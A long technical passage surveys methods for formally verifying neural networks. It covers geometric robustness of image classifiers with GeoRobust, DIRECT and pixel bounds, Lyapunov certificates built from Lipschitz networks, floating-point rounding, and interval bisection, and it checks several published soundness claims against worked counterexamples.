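Let θ hold the parameters of the transformation, which are one or more of a rotation angle, a scaling factor, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Let w(θ) be the network's margin on the transformed image, meaning the correct label's score minus the highest other score. A search over θ has one to four variables, however many pixels the image has.

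To compute a pixel of the transformed image, the program applies the inverse transformation to the pixel's position. This position usually falls between four pixels of the original image, and bilinear interpolation averages their values, giving more weight to the nearer ones. Each pixel value is therefore a continuous function of θ, with kinks where the position crosses from one group of four pixels to the next. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GeoRobust, proves that the slopes of this function are bounded. If the network has a Lipschitz constant, so does w.

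A verifier built for pixel-by-pixel changes would have to let each pixel vary independently over all the values it takes during the rotation. The resulting box contains the rotated images, but also many images that no rotation produces, and the network may misclassify one of those.

The formula that Wang and colleagues print for combining rotation and scaling mistakenly multiplies the cosines in the rotation matrix by the scaling factor but not the sines. For an angle of 20° and a factor of 1.1, the formula rotates the image by 18.3° and scales it by 1.09, so a combined search covers a slightly different range from the stated one.

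### DIRECT: a search without a known constant

GeoRobust is based on DIRECT ("dividing rectangles"), which Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman published in 1993 for functions whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. DIRECT rescales every parameter to the range 0 to 1 and, like ReachLipBnB, evaluates the function at the centre of each box. The two methods differ in how they choose which boxes to cut and how they cut them.

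DIRECT cuts boxes into thirds. The old centre is also the centre of the middle third, so DIRECT reuses its value and evaluates new points only for the two outer thirds. If several sides are equally long, DIRECT evaluates two points along each of them and cuts first in the direction where it found the lowest value. *Lipschitz-inspired HALRECT Algorithm for Derivative-free Global Optimization* (2022) explains that this order places the low values in the larger new boxes.

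If K were known, the program could split the box with the lowest bound v − Kσ, where v is the value at the box's centre and σ is its size (half its longest side in GeoRobust). Since K is unknown, DIRECT splits every box that would have the lowest bound for some positive K. A small K favours boxes with low values and a large K favours big boxes, so each round mixes local and global search. For the same K, the box's bound must also be lower than the best value found so far by at least a small fraction τ of that value. *DIRECTGO* (2021) notes that this condition avoids wasting evaluations on tiny boxes that can hardly improve the result.

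The line with a narrow dip, which misled the searches that used an estimated sawtooth, shows how the rule works. Adding 0.9 to that function lets it represent a margin. The function is then x + 0.9, except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it falls to −0.1 at x = 0.8.

| Round | New points | Values | Boxes to split next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | the whole interval |
| 2 | 0.167 and 0.833 | 1.067 and 0.533 | 0.667 to 1 |
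| 3 | 0.722 and 0.944 | 1.222 and 1.844 | 0.778 to 0.889, and 0 to 0.333 |

After the third round, the box with the lowest bound is the small one around 0.833 for any K below 4.8 and the large one on the left for any K above 4.8, so DIRECT splits both. DIRECT found the dip early because one of its first points happened to lie in it.

Every round splits at least one of the largest boxes, so the centres eventually come arbitrarily close to every point. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) points out that DIRECT therefore finds the global minimum in the limit, even for nonsmooth functions. But without a Lipschitz constant, DIRECT gives no proven lower bound on the minimum, so we can't know when its result is close enough.

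### Batches on a graphics processor

To save evaluations, DIRECT splits few boxes per round, choosing only the box with the lowest value among those of equal size. Wang and colleagues let GeoRobust split more boxes because a graphics processor (GPU) can run a network on many images at once in little more time than on one. For each box, GeoRobust calculates the range of constants K for which the box would beat all boxes of other sizes. It ranks boxes of the same size by the length of this range, splits up to α of them, and evaluates all the new points in one batch.

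The user also sets a maximum depth D, the number of times the program may trisect a box along each parameter. The smallest boxes have sides of 3⁻ᴰ, and with n parameters the search can evaluate at most 3ⁿᴰ points, which form a regular grid. The search stops when it runs out of rounds, evaluations or boxes to split. The argument about centres coming close to every point no longer applies when the depth is limited, because the search never examines anything finer than this grid. On ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, a run took 6.9 seconds with α = 1 and D = 5 and 16.1 seconds with α = 3 and D = 7.

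### Why a positive lower bound is not a proof

GeoRobust reports an image as verified if its estimated lower bound on w is positive. The estimate is

v_best − K̂ · (half the sum of the best box's sides),

where v_best is the lowest value found, the best box is the one with that value at its centre, and K̂ is the steepest slope seen so far between a centre and the new points next to it.

Wang and colleagues state that this estimate lies below the true minimum as long as the best box contains the minimum. The function with the dip is a counterexample. After three evaluations, the steepest observed slope is (1.4 − 0.533)/0.333 = 2.6, and the best box, which runs from 0.667 to 1, contains the minimum. The estimate is 0.533 − 2.6/6 = 0.1, which is above the true minimum of −0.1. The slope reaches 19 inside the dip, but the three evaluations don't reveal this. One more split raises K̂ to 11.8 and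 lowers the estimate to −0.12, so in this case a longer run corrects the error.

The formula would be unsound even with a valid constant, because it ignores every box except the best one. Suppose K = 6 is valid, the best box has value 0.5 and half-width 0.01, and another box has value 0.8 and half-width 1/6. The formula gives 0.44, but w could fall to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 in the other box. A sound bound would be the lowest centre bound over all boxes, with a certified K.

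A proof using a certified Lipschitz constant would be practical for a small network and one parameter. The certified constant for w is the network's constant times a bound on how fast the image changes. For a 28 × 28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the slopes of the interpolation limit this change to a Euclidean distance of at most about 8 per degree of rotation. If the margin has a constant of 10 with respect to the image, then K, the constant for w, is 80 per degree. When every evaluated margin is at least 5, a proof over a range of 100° needs about 800 evenly spaced evaluations. For a deep classifier, the norm product can be so large that the proof would need too many evaluations to be practical. Wang and colleagues prove only that the worst-case number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

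### The match with grid search

Wang and colleagues tested GeoRobust on networks for MNIST digits and for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They compared it with a grid search of 2,000 evaluations per image and with published figures for other tools. TSS adds random noise to the input and gives guarantees that hold with high probability. DeepG encloses every pixel between linear bounds and passes these through the network. The table gives the share of test images for which each method reports that the label is correct and cannot change.

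| Images and transformation | GeoRobust | Grid search | TSS | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | 98.2% | 98.2% | 97.4% | at most 85.8% |
| MNIST, scaling up to 30% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR10, rotation up to 10° | 74.8% | 74.8% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR10, rotation up to 30° | 66.4% | 66.4% | 63.6% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR10, scaling up to 30% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 58.8% | 0.0% |

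The grid search finds a misclassified version of every image it rejects, so the true share of robust images cannot exceed its figure, though it could be lower if a failure lies between grid points. GeoRobust's figure matches the grid's exactly, which shows that it missed no failure the grid could find, but the other tools' figures are lower partly because they must also cover the angles between grid points.

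The number of evaluations explains the agreement. GeoRobust ran with D = 5 and used 244 evaluations per image on average, about as many as the 3⁵ = 243 points in a complete grid at that depth. With one parameter, it was therefore in effect a grid search, with points about 0.4° apart for the MNIST rotations. It took 0.18 seconds per MNIST image and 0.72 seconds per CIFAR10 image.

The choice of boxes matters more when several parameters vary. The next test used ResNet50 on ImageNet, with rotations up to 20°, scaling up to 10% and shifts up to 22.4 pixels. The network classified 74% of the unchanged images correctly.

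| Transformation | Parameters | GeoRobust: verified | Evaluations | Time | Grid: verified | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | 58% | 667 | 2.4 s | 58% | 2,000 | 4.7 s |
| Shift | 2 | 57% | 1,046 | 3.6 s | 59% | 5,000 | 11.9 s |
| Scaling and shift | 3 | 57% | 1,170 | 4.0 s | 57% | 10,000 | 28.6 s |
| All | 4 | 46% | 1,295 | 4.5 s | 46% | 100,000 | 251.3 s |

With all four parameters, GeoRobust reached the same figure as the grid using about one eightieth of the evaluations, which is good evidence that it finds bad transformations efficiently. But the grid is a weak reference here, because 100,000 points allow only about 18 settings per parameter, so neighbouring rotations are more than 2° apart. Where GeoRobust's figure is lower, as for shifts, it may have found failures that the grid missed, or its estimated bound may have been negative for robust images.

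### Eighteen ImageNet classifiers

GeoRobust needs only the network's outputs, so Wang and colleagues could compare 18 ImageNet classifiers, the largest with 300 million parameters, under all four kinds of change at once. The large version of BEiT, a vision transformer, was the most robust. It classified 85.6% of the unchanged images correctly, and GeoRobust reported 58.2% as verified. ResNet34 was the least robust, with 64.4% classified correctly and 9.0% reported as verified. For every classifier, the search took less than 11 seconds per image on average.

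For each network, the paper also reports accuracy under attack, presumably the share of images for which the search found no misclassified version. This can be much higher than the verified share. For the transformer Swin, the figures are 34.6% and 13.2%, so for about a fifth of the images GeoRobust found neither a misclassified version nor a positive bound.

Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters are more robust. This often holds within a family. The large versions of BEiT and of ViT, another transformer, each score 6 points higher than the smaller ones. But across all 18 networks, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and the verified share is only about 0.1. For example, Swin has 88 million parameters and scores 13.2%, while gMLP has 19 million and scores 36.8%. The advice to add layers rather than width is based mainly on the ResNets. ResNet101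 scores 48.2%, while the wider ResNet50 scores 40.0% despite having more parameters. But ResNet152, which is deeper than ResNet101, scores 46.2%.

H²V, a later tool from *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025), also searches the network's output over the transformation. Like Vood, it searches along a space-filling curve, and it estimates the constant during the search. The search may settle on a local minimum and wrongly report an image as robust, but Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio identify conditions under which this cannot happen. Outside those conditions, they found no wrong result on a large set of benchmarks, including one designed to expose unsound verifiers. H²V handles ResNet152, vision transformers and video classifiers.

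### Bounding the pixels instead of the network

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies Lipschitz optimization before the image reaches the network, to bound each pixel's value by straight lines in the transformation parameter. A separate verifier must then prove that the network gives every image within those bounds the same label. Because all the pixels share the same parameter, the bounds exclude many combinations of pixel values that independent intervals would allow. The method builds on DeepG, which uses one line below and one above each pixel's values, whereas Batten and colleagues use two lines on one side.

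For each pixel, the program works as follows.

1. Sample: compute the pixel's value for a number of parameter settings.
2. Fit: find the line that lies below all the samples with the smallest average gap, by linear programming. For two lines, divide the range at a sample and fit one line to each part, while keeping both below the samples everywhere. The lower bound is the larger of the two lines.
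3. Shift: find how far the bound rises above the pixel's true value anywhere in the range, and lower it by that amount.

The upper bound works the same way with the signs reversed. The third step turns a fit to samples into a bound that holds for every setting.

Take a row of three pixels with the values 1, 0 and 1, and shift the image by s, from 0 to 2 pixels. One of the end pixels then has the value |s − 1|. With samples at s = 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2, the best single line below them is the constant 0.2. This is 0.2 too high at s = 1, so the program lowers the line to 0. With two lines, the fit gives 1 − s and s − 1. The larger of these equals the pixel's value at every s, so the program doesn't need to lower them. The upper bound is 1 in both cases. The area between the bounds is 2 with one line and 1 with two.

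### A certified constant for each pixel

The violation in step 3 is the fitted bound minus the pixel's value. The program finds the maximum violation to within a tolerance ε by branch and bound, using the centre bound with the signs reversed.

Batten and colleagues calculate the constant from the original image and the formula for the transformation, without using the network's weights, so a deeper network does not loosen it. They prove that, as in a ReLU network, it is enough to bound the slopes away from the kinks. They work out which groups of four neighbouring pixels the position can pass through, bound the slope of the interpolation in each group by interval arithmetic, and combine these bounds with the speed at which the position moves. They then add the slope of the fitted line. In the three-pixel example, neighbouring values differ by 1 and the position moves one pixel per unit of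 s, so the constant for the pixel is 1.

The printed algorithm returns the largest violation found, which may be up to ε too small. A bound lowered by only the violation found could still slightly exceed the pixel's value, so a sound program has to lower it by a further ε. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) does this in its version of the method. It also adds points that the earlier code left out when looking for the steepest slope, without which the Lipschitz constant could be too small.

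### The results behind "32% more"

Batten and colleagues compare two-line bounds with one-line bounds on 50 MNIST images, using the same verifier, VENUS, and a limit of 30 minutes per image. VENUS, like SHERLOCK, gives each ReLU a 0-or-1 variable. In the abstract, they claim that their method resolves up to 32% more cases, which matches their results for a small convolutional network.

| Transformation | Verified, one line | Verified, two lines |
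|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% |
| Shear, 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| Scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Shift, 0.15 | 0% | 32% |

For both shears and shifts, the figure of 32 is a difference in percentage points, equal to 16 of 50 images. The gain was at most 6 points on a network with two fully connected layers, and almost nothing could be verified either way on one with six.

The second line helps less in the comparison with DeepG. For rotations of MNIST digits by up to 30°, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images, while Batten and colleagues certified 90.8% with one line and 92.9% with two. For a combined rotation and shear of CIFAR10 images, the figures are 54.2%, 65.0% and 66.0%. Most of the improvement there comes from VENUS, which is more exact than DeepG's verifier, and from the added requirement that pixel values stay within their allowed range.

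When VENUS cannot verify an image, it may return a counterexample, which may not be a real transformed image. With a shear of 0.2 on the two-layer network, the paper counts 80% of the images as falsified with one line and 74% with two, and the rest as verified. At least three images that VENUS had "falsified" with the looser one-line bounds were therefore provably robust. Their counterexamples satisfied the pixel bounds but could not be produced by any shear.

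GeoRobust can prove that an image is not robust by finding a transformation that changes the label, whereas pixel bounds that include ε can prove that an image is robust for every setting in the range, provided the verifier is sound. However, the verifier has to analyse the network's layers, and the networks in these experiments are tiny compared with ResNet50.

### Narrower ranges and camera motion

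Batten and colleagues preferred tighter bounds to dividing the range of angles, because every part needs its own run of a slow verifier. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, reach the opposite conclusion with Super-DeepG, a version of DeepG for GPUs. They replace the branch and bound with a single pass that divides the range into N equal parts, evaluates the gap between the pixel and the fitted line at all the midpoints at once, and subtracts K times half the width of a part. The amount subtracted is at most ε if N is at least K · (width of the range)/(2ε). They also replace the linear program with a formula, which relies on the fact that the best line must touch at least one sample.

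For MNIST digits rotated by up to ±30°, Super-DeepG certified 98% of the images in 0.40 seconds each, while DeepG took 211 seconds per image to certify the same share. Part of this 526-fold difference comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on a CPU. When the range is split into 6° parts, Batten and colleagues' published result is better, with 91% of images certified against Super-DeepG's 86%. With 1° parts, Super-DeepG certified every image that the network classifies correctly. Over a narrow range, a pixel's value changes almost linearly with the angle, so adding a second linear bound helps little.

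Super-DeepG also handles TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. A network without special training classified 59% of the unrotated images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18% of the images for rotations up to 5°. This required splitting the rotation range into parts only 0.02° wide.

Durand and colleagues extend the pixel bounds from flat transformations to a moving camera viewing a flat object, such as a road sign or a runway. Each pixel's position is then a ratio of two expressions, and the Lipschitz constant exists only while the denominator stays away from zero. They found that when the camera turns to the side, this condition fails only beyond about 72°, far outside the ranges they tested. They work out by hand where the position changes fastest, so the program has to check only two or three angles to bound the rate of change.

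The proofs cover only small movements. On MNIST, they cover 76% of the images for camera turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. For a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible, they cover 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. They cover none of the road signs, but 178 of those runs timed out, so the result does not show that camera motion would fool the network on every sign. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) addresses the case where several objects in a controller's view move in different ways, which again adds parameters.

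## Lyapunov functions from networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

ReachLipBnB computes a Lipschitz constant for a trained network. The alternative is to choose an architecture whose constant is fixed before training. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) do this for two networks that they train together, a controller and a Lyapunov function that certifies it.

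A Lyapunov function V assigns a number, much like an energy, to every state of a system. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. If V falls at every state where V = r, no trajectory that starts in the region V ≤ r can leave it. A single state where V rises could let a trajectory escape, so the conditions must be checked over the whole region, not only at sampled states. A machine's state is usually a few positions, angles and speeds, so the region has few dimensions, which suits a search over boxes.

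Wei and colleagues also allow a bounded disturbance, such as wind or friction, which can keep the system from settling exactly at the target. They therefore require V to fall only outside a ball of radius μ around it, at a rate of at least ω(x), a small positive function of the state. Their program checks that V is positive outside a small ball, that the ball of radius μ lies inside the region V ≤ r, and that V falls fast enough in the rest of that region.

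### Fixing the constant in the architecture

If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, describes three ways of training them. The first adds a penalty that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths. The penalty competes with the training loss, so the matrix may never become exactly orthogonal and this bound remains unproved. The second starts from orthogonal matrices and keeps them orthogonal at every training update. The third computes the weights from other parameters, using a formula that gives the layer a constant of at most 1 whatever values those parameters take.

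The Cayley transform is one such formula. For any square matrix θ, if A = θ − θᵀ, then the weight matrix (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ is orthogonal. For example, if θ is a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.5 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, the weight matrix is a rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Training can therefore change θ without affecting the Lipschitz constant.

Spectral normalization is a simpler method that divides each matrix by its norm. But power iteration, the usual way to compute the norm, approaches it from below, as Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Dividing by a value that is slightly too small leaves the matrix with a norm slightly above 1.

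Wei and colleagues mainly use sandwich layers, which place the activation between two matrices and rely on its slope lying between 0 and 1. The norms of the two matrices can multiply to 2 while the layer's Lipschitz constant is still 1, so the layer can represent more functions. On an inverted pendulum, the certified region covered 74% of the state space with sandwich layers, 61% with orthogonal layers and 60% with spectral normalization.

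To get a Lipschitz constant γ other than 1, the network multiplies both its input and its last layer by √γ. In principle, this limit restricts the choice of V very little, because any positive multiple of a Lyapunov function is also a Lyapunov function. A controller can't be scaled down as freely, because its output must be large enough to control the system. Wei and colleagues give V a constant of 1 in five of their six systems, but the controllers' constants range from 3 to 84.

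### Three lower bounds for a box

Let w be the function that must not be negative, c the centre of a box, and v the vector of half its side lengths. Every point of the box is c + d, where |dᵢ| ≤ vᵢ for each i. The length ‖v‖ is half the box's diagonal.

The first bound is the centre bound, w(c) − K‖v‖.

The second uses the gradient g at the centre. Taylor's theorem gives

w(c + d) = w(c) + g·d + ½ dᵀH(x′)d,

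where H is the matrix of second derivatives and x′ is some point between c and c + d. The term g·d is never below −Σ|gᵢ|vᵢ. If M limits the norm of H everywhere, the last term is never below −½M‖v‖². Therefore

w ≥ w(c) − Σ|gᵢ|vᵢ − ½M‖v‖²,

which is the gradient bound that Sharifi and Fazlyab used.

For the third bound, the expansion goes one step further and uses the second derivatives at the centre itself. If T limits the norm of the derivative of H with respect to each input, then

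w ≥ w(c) − Σ|gᵢ|vᵢ − ½ Σ|Hᵢⱼ(c)|vᵢvⱼ − (T/6)‖v‖² Σvᵢ.

The terms with K, M and T shrink with the first, second and third powers of the box's width, but the total error of the third bound shrinks only with the second power. An example is w(x) = x² on a box with centre 0.5 and half-width h, with K = 2 and M = 2. The third derivative is zero, so T = 0.

| Half-width h | True minimum | Error of centre bound | Error of gradient bound | Error of third bound |
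|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.2401 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

At the left end of the box, where the linear term is lowest, the quadratic term adds h², but the bound subtracts h². A third-order error would require minimising the two terms together over the box. The third bound still has a better factor because it uses the actual curvature at the centre, whereas M must account for the most curved part of the network. The program computes all three bounds and keeps the highest.

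Fixed layer constants also help limit M and T. Each hidden layer adds a term to H containing the activation's second derivative and the slopes of the layers before and after it, which the design already limits. For orthogonal layers and L − 1 hidden layers, Wei and colleagues prove M = γ^(3/2) · s · (L − 1), where s is the activation's largest second derivative, which is 0.77 for the hyperbolic tangent. The limit T grows with the square of the depth. In ordinary networks with random weights, the corresponding limit on H grew much faster with depth.

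### Fewer boxes, but only for smooth functions

To close the gap to a tolerance δ, the program may have to shrink each box's half diagonal to δ/K with the centre bound, but only to √(δ/M) with the gradient bound. Filling an n-dimensional region with boxes of width w takes on the order of 1/wⁿ boxes, so the gradient bound reduces the worst-case number from the order of (K/δ)ⁿ to (M/δ)^(n/2). For four inputs, a region with sides of 1, K = M = 1 and δ = 0.001, Wei and colleagues' formulas give 1.6 · 10¹³ boxes for the centre bound and 1.6 · 10⁷ for the gradient bound. They prove no separate limit for the third bound, and its error gives no reason to expect a better exponent.

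A ReLU network has no valid M because its gradient jumps at the kinks, so the formula can give a false bound. For example, w(x) = −ReLU(x) has a minimum of −0.1 on the box from −0.3 to 0.1. At the centre, x = −0.1, the value and the first and second derivatives are all zero, so with M = 0 the formula gives a lower bound of 0, which is above the true minimum. Wei and colleagues therefore build V with hyperbolic tangents.

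The decrease condition doesn't get the full benefit because parts of it aren't smooth. The controller can use ReLU, and the program clips its output to the actuator's limits. The condition also contains the length of a vector, which has a kink at zero. Wei and colleagues expand V and the equations of motion separately and bound the remaining parts with Lipschitz constants. One resulting term is the controller's Lipschitz constant times half the diagonal, times the effect of the control signal on V. This term shrinks only linearly with the width, and the controller's constant is 84 for the cartpole. A smooth controller would remove some of the kinks, but the clipping would still leave others.

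### Six systems

The table shows average times over four training runs, for a V with one hidden layer of 128 units. Wei and colleagues ran their program on a GPU and compared it with dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas that runs on a CPU. The last column gives the lowest value of ω outside the inner ball, which matters for the stopping rule.

| System | State variables | V positive | V falls | V falls, dReal | Lowest ω |
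|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.31 s | 0.71 s | 989 s, two of four runs timed out | 0.006 |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 0.31 s | 1.92 s | 3.8 s | 0.0002 |
| Third-order system | 3 | 0.34 s | 1.29 s | 107 s, three of four runs timed out | 0.0005 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 0.35 s | 13.3 s | over 4 h | 0.0000005 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.79 s | 506 s | over 6 h | 0.00000012 |
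| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 9.05 s | 9.53 h | over 12 h | 0.00000024 |

The program reported success in every training run. The arm's decrease check took almost 4,000 times as long as its positivity check and did not finish within 12 hours on a CPU. Wei and colleagues also calculated interval bounds on the derivatives over each box for the arm, so the arm's result doesn't come from the fixed constants alone.

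The higher-order bounds are unnecessary for two inputs. On the pendulum, the decrease check took 0.17 seconds with the centre bound alone. On the cartpole, however, neither the positivity check nor the decrease check finished within four hours without them. For the arm, proving that the inner ball lies in the region took 5 hours with the centre bound alone and 7.7 seconds with all three bounds.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN completed the positivity checks in 0.9 to 14 seconds. Its decrease check took 4.4 seconds on the pendulum and failed on the other five systems, four times because a bound evaluated to "not a number" and once because of an internal error. These failures give little indication of how tight its bounds would have been.

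Network depth and the size of the Lipschitz constant both affect the running time. Going from one hidden layer to three raised the time for the cartpole's decrease check from 13 to 78 seconds. Halving V's constant for the arm cut the time from 9.5 to 5.1 hours, but part of that reduction may come from a looser requirement. Wei and colleagues point out that scaling V down shrinks both its values and the errors, which makes the same absolute tolerance easier to meet.

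The certified region covers 72% of the state space for the pendulum, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller, and 5.4% for the cartpole, compared with 0.19%. In an extra test on a ring of connected units, the certified share fell from 87% with two units to 0.85% with eight. Much of this drop is due to geometry, since even the largest ball that fits inside an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it.

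### What "success" proves

The program splits every box whose lower bound is negative. It reports success when no negative lower bound remains, and failure when an upper bound on some box's minimum is negative. It also reports success when the lowest upper bound and the lowest lower bound differ by at most δ, which was 10⁻⁶ in all the experiments. In that case the lowest lower bound may still be negative, so the result proves only that w ≥ −δ.

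For the decrease condition, it means V changes at a rate of at most −ω(x) + δ. On the first three systems in the table, ω is at least 200 times as large as δ, so V still falls. On the other three, ω is smaller than δ near the inner ball, and the proof would allow V to rise slightly there. For the quadrotor and the arm, ω exceeds δ only at states more than 1 away from the target. Wei and colleagues do not report which exit ended each run. The proof is complete for any run that stopped because no negative lower bound was left.

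One fix is to subtract δ from w before the search. A successful search then proves w − δ ≥ −δ, which is equivalent to the original condition w ≥ 0. The networks would have to satisfy the condition with some margin, and the search would take longer if that margin were small.

The choice of r leaves another gap. Wei and colleagues set it to the lowest value of V at sampled points on the boundary of the state space. V could be lower between the samples, in which case the region V ≤ r would reach the boundary and a trajectory could leave there. The three checks do not rule this out. Lowering r by more than V's built-in Lipschitz constant times the greatest distance from any boundary point to the nearest sample would easily fix this.

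### When the program rounds

All these bounds assume real arithmetic, but computers round their results. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so between 8,388,608 and 16,777,216 the format contains only whole numbers. Suppose one layer adds 8,388,608 to its input and the next subtracts it. In real arithmetic the output equals the input, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.49 becomes 0 and 0.51 becomes 1, a slope of 50. Two inputs closer to 0.5, one on each side, give an even steeper slope, so choosing a somewhat larger constant doesn't help.

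Rounding can also make the calculated Lipschitz constant wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with tiny weights for which an earlier certifier calculated a constant of 0, because the numbers were too small for its arithmetic. The paper's certifier uses exact fractions and returns 7.3 · 10⁻¹².

Murray showed with the same certifier that exact fractions do not protect against rounding in the network itself. He added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. Without this change, the same kind of search found no false certificates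 at the usual distances. Specially constructed inputs did produce false certificates, but only at distances of about 10⁻⁶ or less.

Murray's solution keeps the constant K for real numbers and bounds the rounding error separately, once at the tested input and once over the whole region around it. For a box, this would mean subtracting both error bounds from the centre bound. His theory requires activations that the computer evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU but not the hyperbolic tangent, so it doesn't cover the smooth networks that Wei and colleagues need for their higher-order bounds. Those bounds have no term for rounding, and a decrease of 10⁻⁷ is small enough for 32-bit rounding errors to matter.

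Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested whether general tools for checking C programs could prove properties of the code that actually runs. Their benchmark includes 18 ReLU networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1 and two to four inputs. Each input can vary by up to 0.1 either side of −1.5, so with k inputs the farthest corner is 0.1√k from the centre, and in real arithmetic the output can rise by at most 0.1√k above its value there. For each network, three claims that allow a rise of one, two or four times this amount are labelled "safe". Another three, based on 10 million random tests, are labelled "unsafe".

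The "safe" labels depend on a Lipschitz constant that holds for exact real-number arithmetic. Where the allowed rise is two or four times the Lipschitz bound, the margin is ample for ordinary rounding errors. The strictest claim has no such margin unless the network is less steep than its constant permits, so its label is very plausible but unproved for the 32-bit program.

With 15 minutes of processor time per claim, CBMC gave the right answer for 55 of the 108 claims, ESBMC for 16 and Pinaka for 14. The other five tools solved none. No tool gave a wrong answer on these networks, although CBMC wrongly reported 121 errors elsewhere in the benchmark. Ten of ESBMC's 16 answers were for the smallest networks, which have about 70 parameters each. The other six, for larger networks, were all counterexamples. In real arithmetic, one evaluation at the centre of the input region and the known Lipschitz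 constant are enough to prove each of the 54 safe claims. Adding a rounding bound like Murray's could make that proof valid for the program too, but his theory would first have to be extended to the skip connections in these networks.

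## Interval bisection on the same problems

Most verifiers for networks with few inputs split boxes, as ReachLipBnB does, but compute their bounds by passing each box through the network one layer at a time and tracking the values each unit can take. The simplest of these methods keeps an interval for each unit, and the tighter ones keep linear functions of the inputs. Each box therefore gets its own bound, whereas ReachLipBnB applies one Lipschitz constant throughout a search.

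### Plain and symbolic intervals

With plain intervals, the program stores the lowest and highest value of every unit. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it takes the highest value of each unit with a positive weight and the lowest value of each unit with a negative weight. ReLU never decreases, so the program only has to apply it to the two ends of an interval.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, introduced the verifier ReluVal. (They are a different group from the one behind GeoRobust.) They show the weakness of plain intervals on a network with the output

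ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y), for x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5.

The claim is that the output never exceeds 20. The hidden units range from 11 to 27 and from 5 to 11, so interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0 and 22, which is too loose to prove the claim. An output of 22 would need x = 6 and y = 5 in one unit but x = 4 and y = 1 in the other. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. This dependency problem shrinks when the range of y is split at 3. The output bounds are then 2 to 16 on one half and 6 to 20 on the other, which proves the claim.

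Symbolic intervals avoid the problem here without splitting the box. For each unit, ReluVal stores a lower and an upper bound as equations in the inputs. Both hidden units stay positive on the box, so ReLU changes nothing and the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. ReluVal inserts the intervals for x and y only after this simplification, which gives the exact range, 6 to 16.

If a unit's input stays negative, its output is 0. If the input may change sign, no single linear equation describes the output, so ReluVal uses 0 as the lower bound. It keeps the upper equation if that equation is positive over the whole box, and otherwise replaces it with its highest value, a constant that doesn't depend on the network's inputs. On the V-shaped network, ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x) for x between 0 and 1, the inputs to both units change sign. Each unit gets the interval from 0 to 1, so the sum gets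 0 to 2, the same as with plain intervals, although the true range is 0 to 1.

### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps the connection to the inputs even when a unit changes sign. Suppose the input t of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through its kink. The program replaces each such unit by these two lines and combines them through the layers, choosing the upper or lower line according to the signs of the weights. This gives linear lower and upper bounds on the output. The minimum of a linear function a·x + b over a box with centre c and half side lengths vᵢ is a·c + b − Σ|aᵢ|vᵢ, so the last step is a short formula.

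For the V, the upper lines are x and 1 − x, which add up to 1, the true maximum. With α = 0, the lower bound is 0, the true minimum. A centre bound with the best Lipschitz constant, 2, gives the range −1 to 1 on the same box.

The relaxation is not always exact. The line with a narrow dip, w(x) = ReLU(x) − 18·ReLU(x − 0.7) + 36·ReLU(x − 0.8) − 18·ReLU(x − 0.9), has a minimum of −1 on the interval from 0 to 1. Plain intervals give a lower bound of −7.2. The relaxation gives

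w(x) ≥ −6.2x + 36α(x − 0.8),

where α is the slope chosen for the unit with weight 36. With α = 0 the bound is −6.2, and with the best choice, about 0.17, it is −4.96. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can improve α by gradient steps and stop whenever it likes. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN takes the first part of its name from this parameter.

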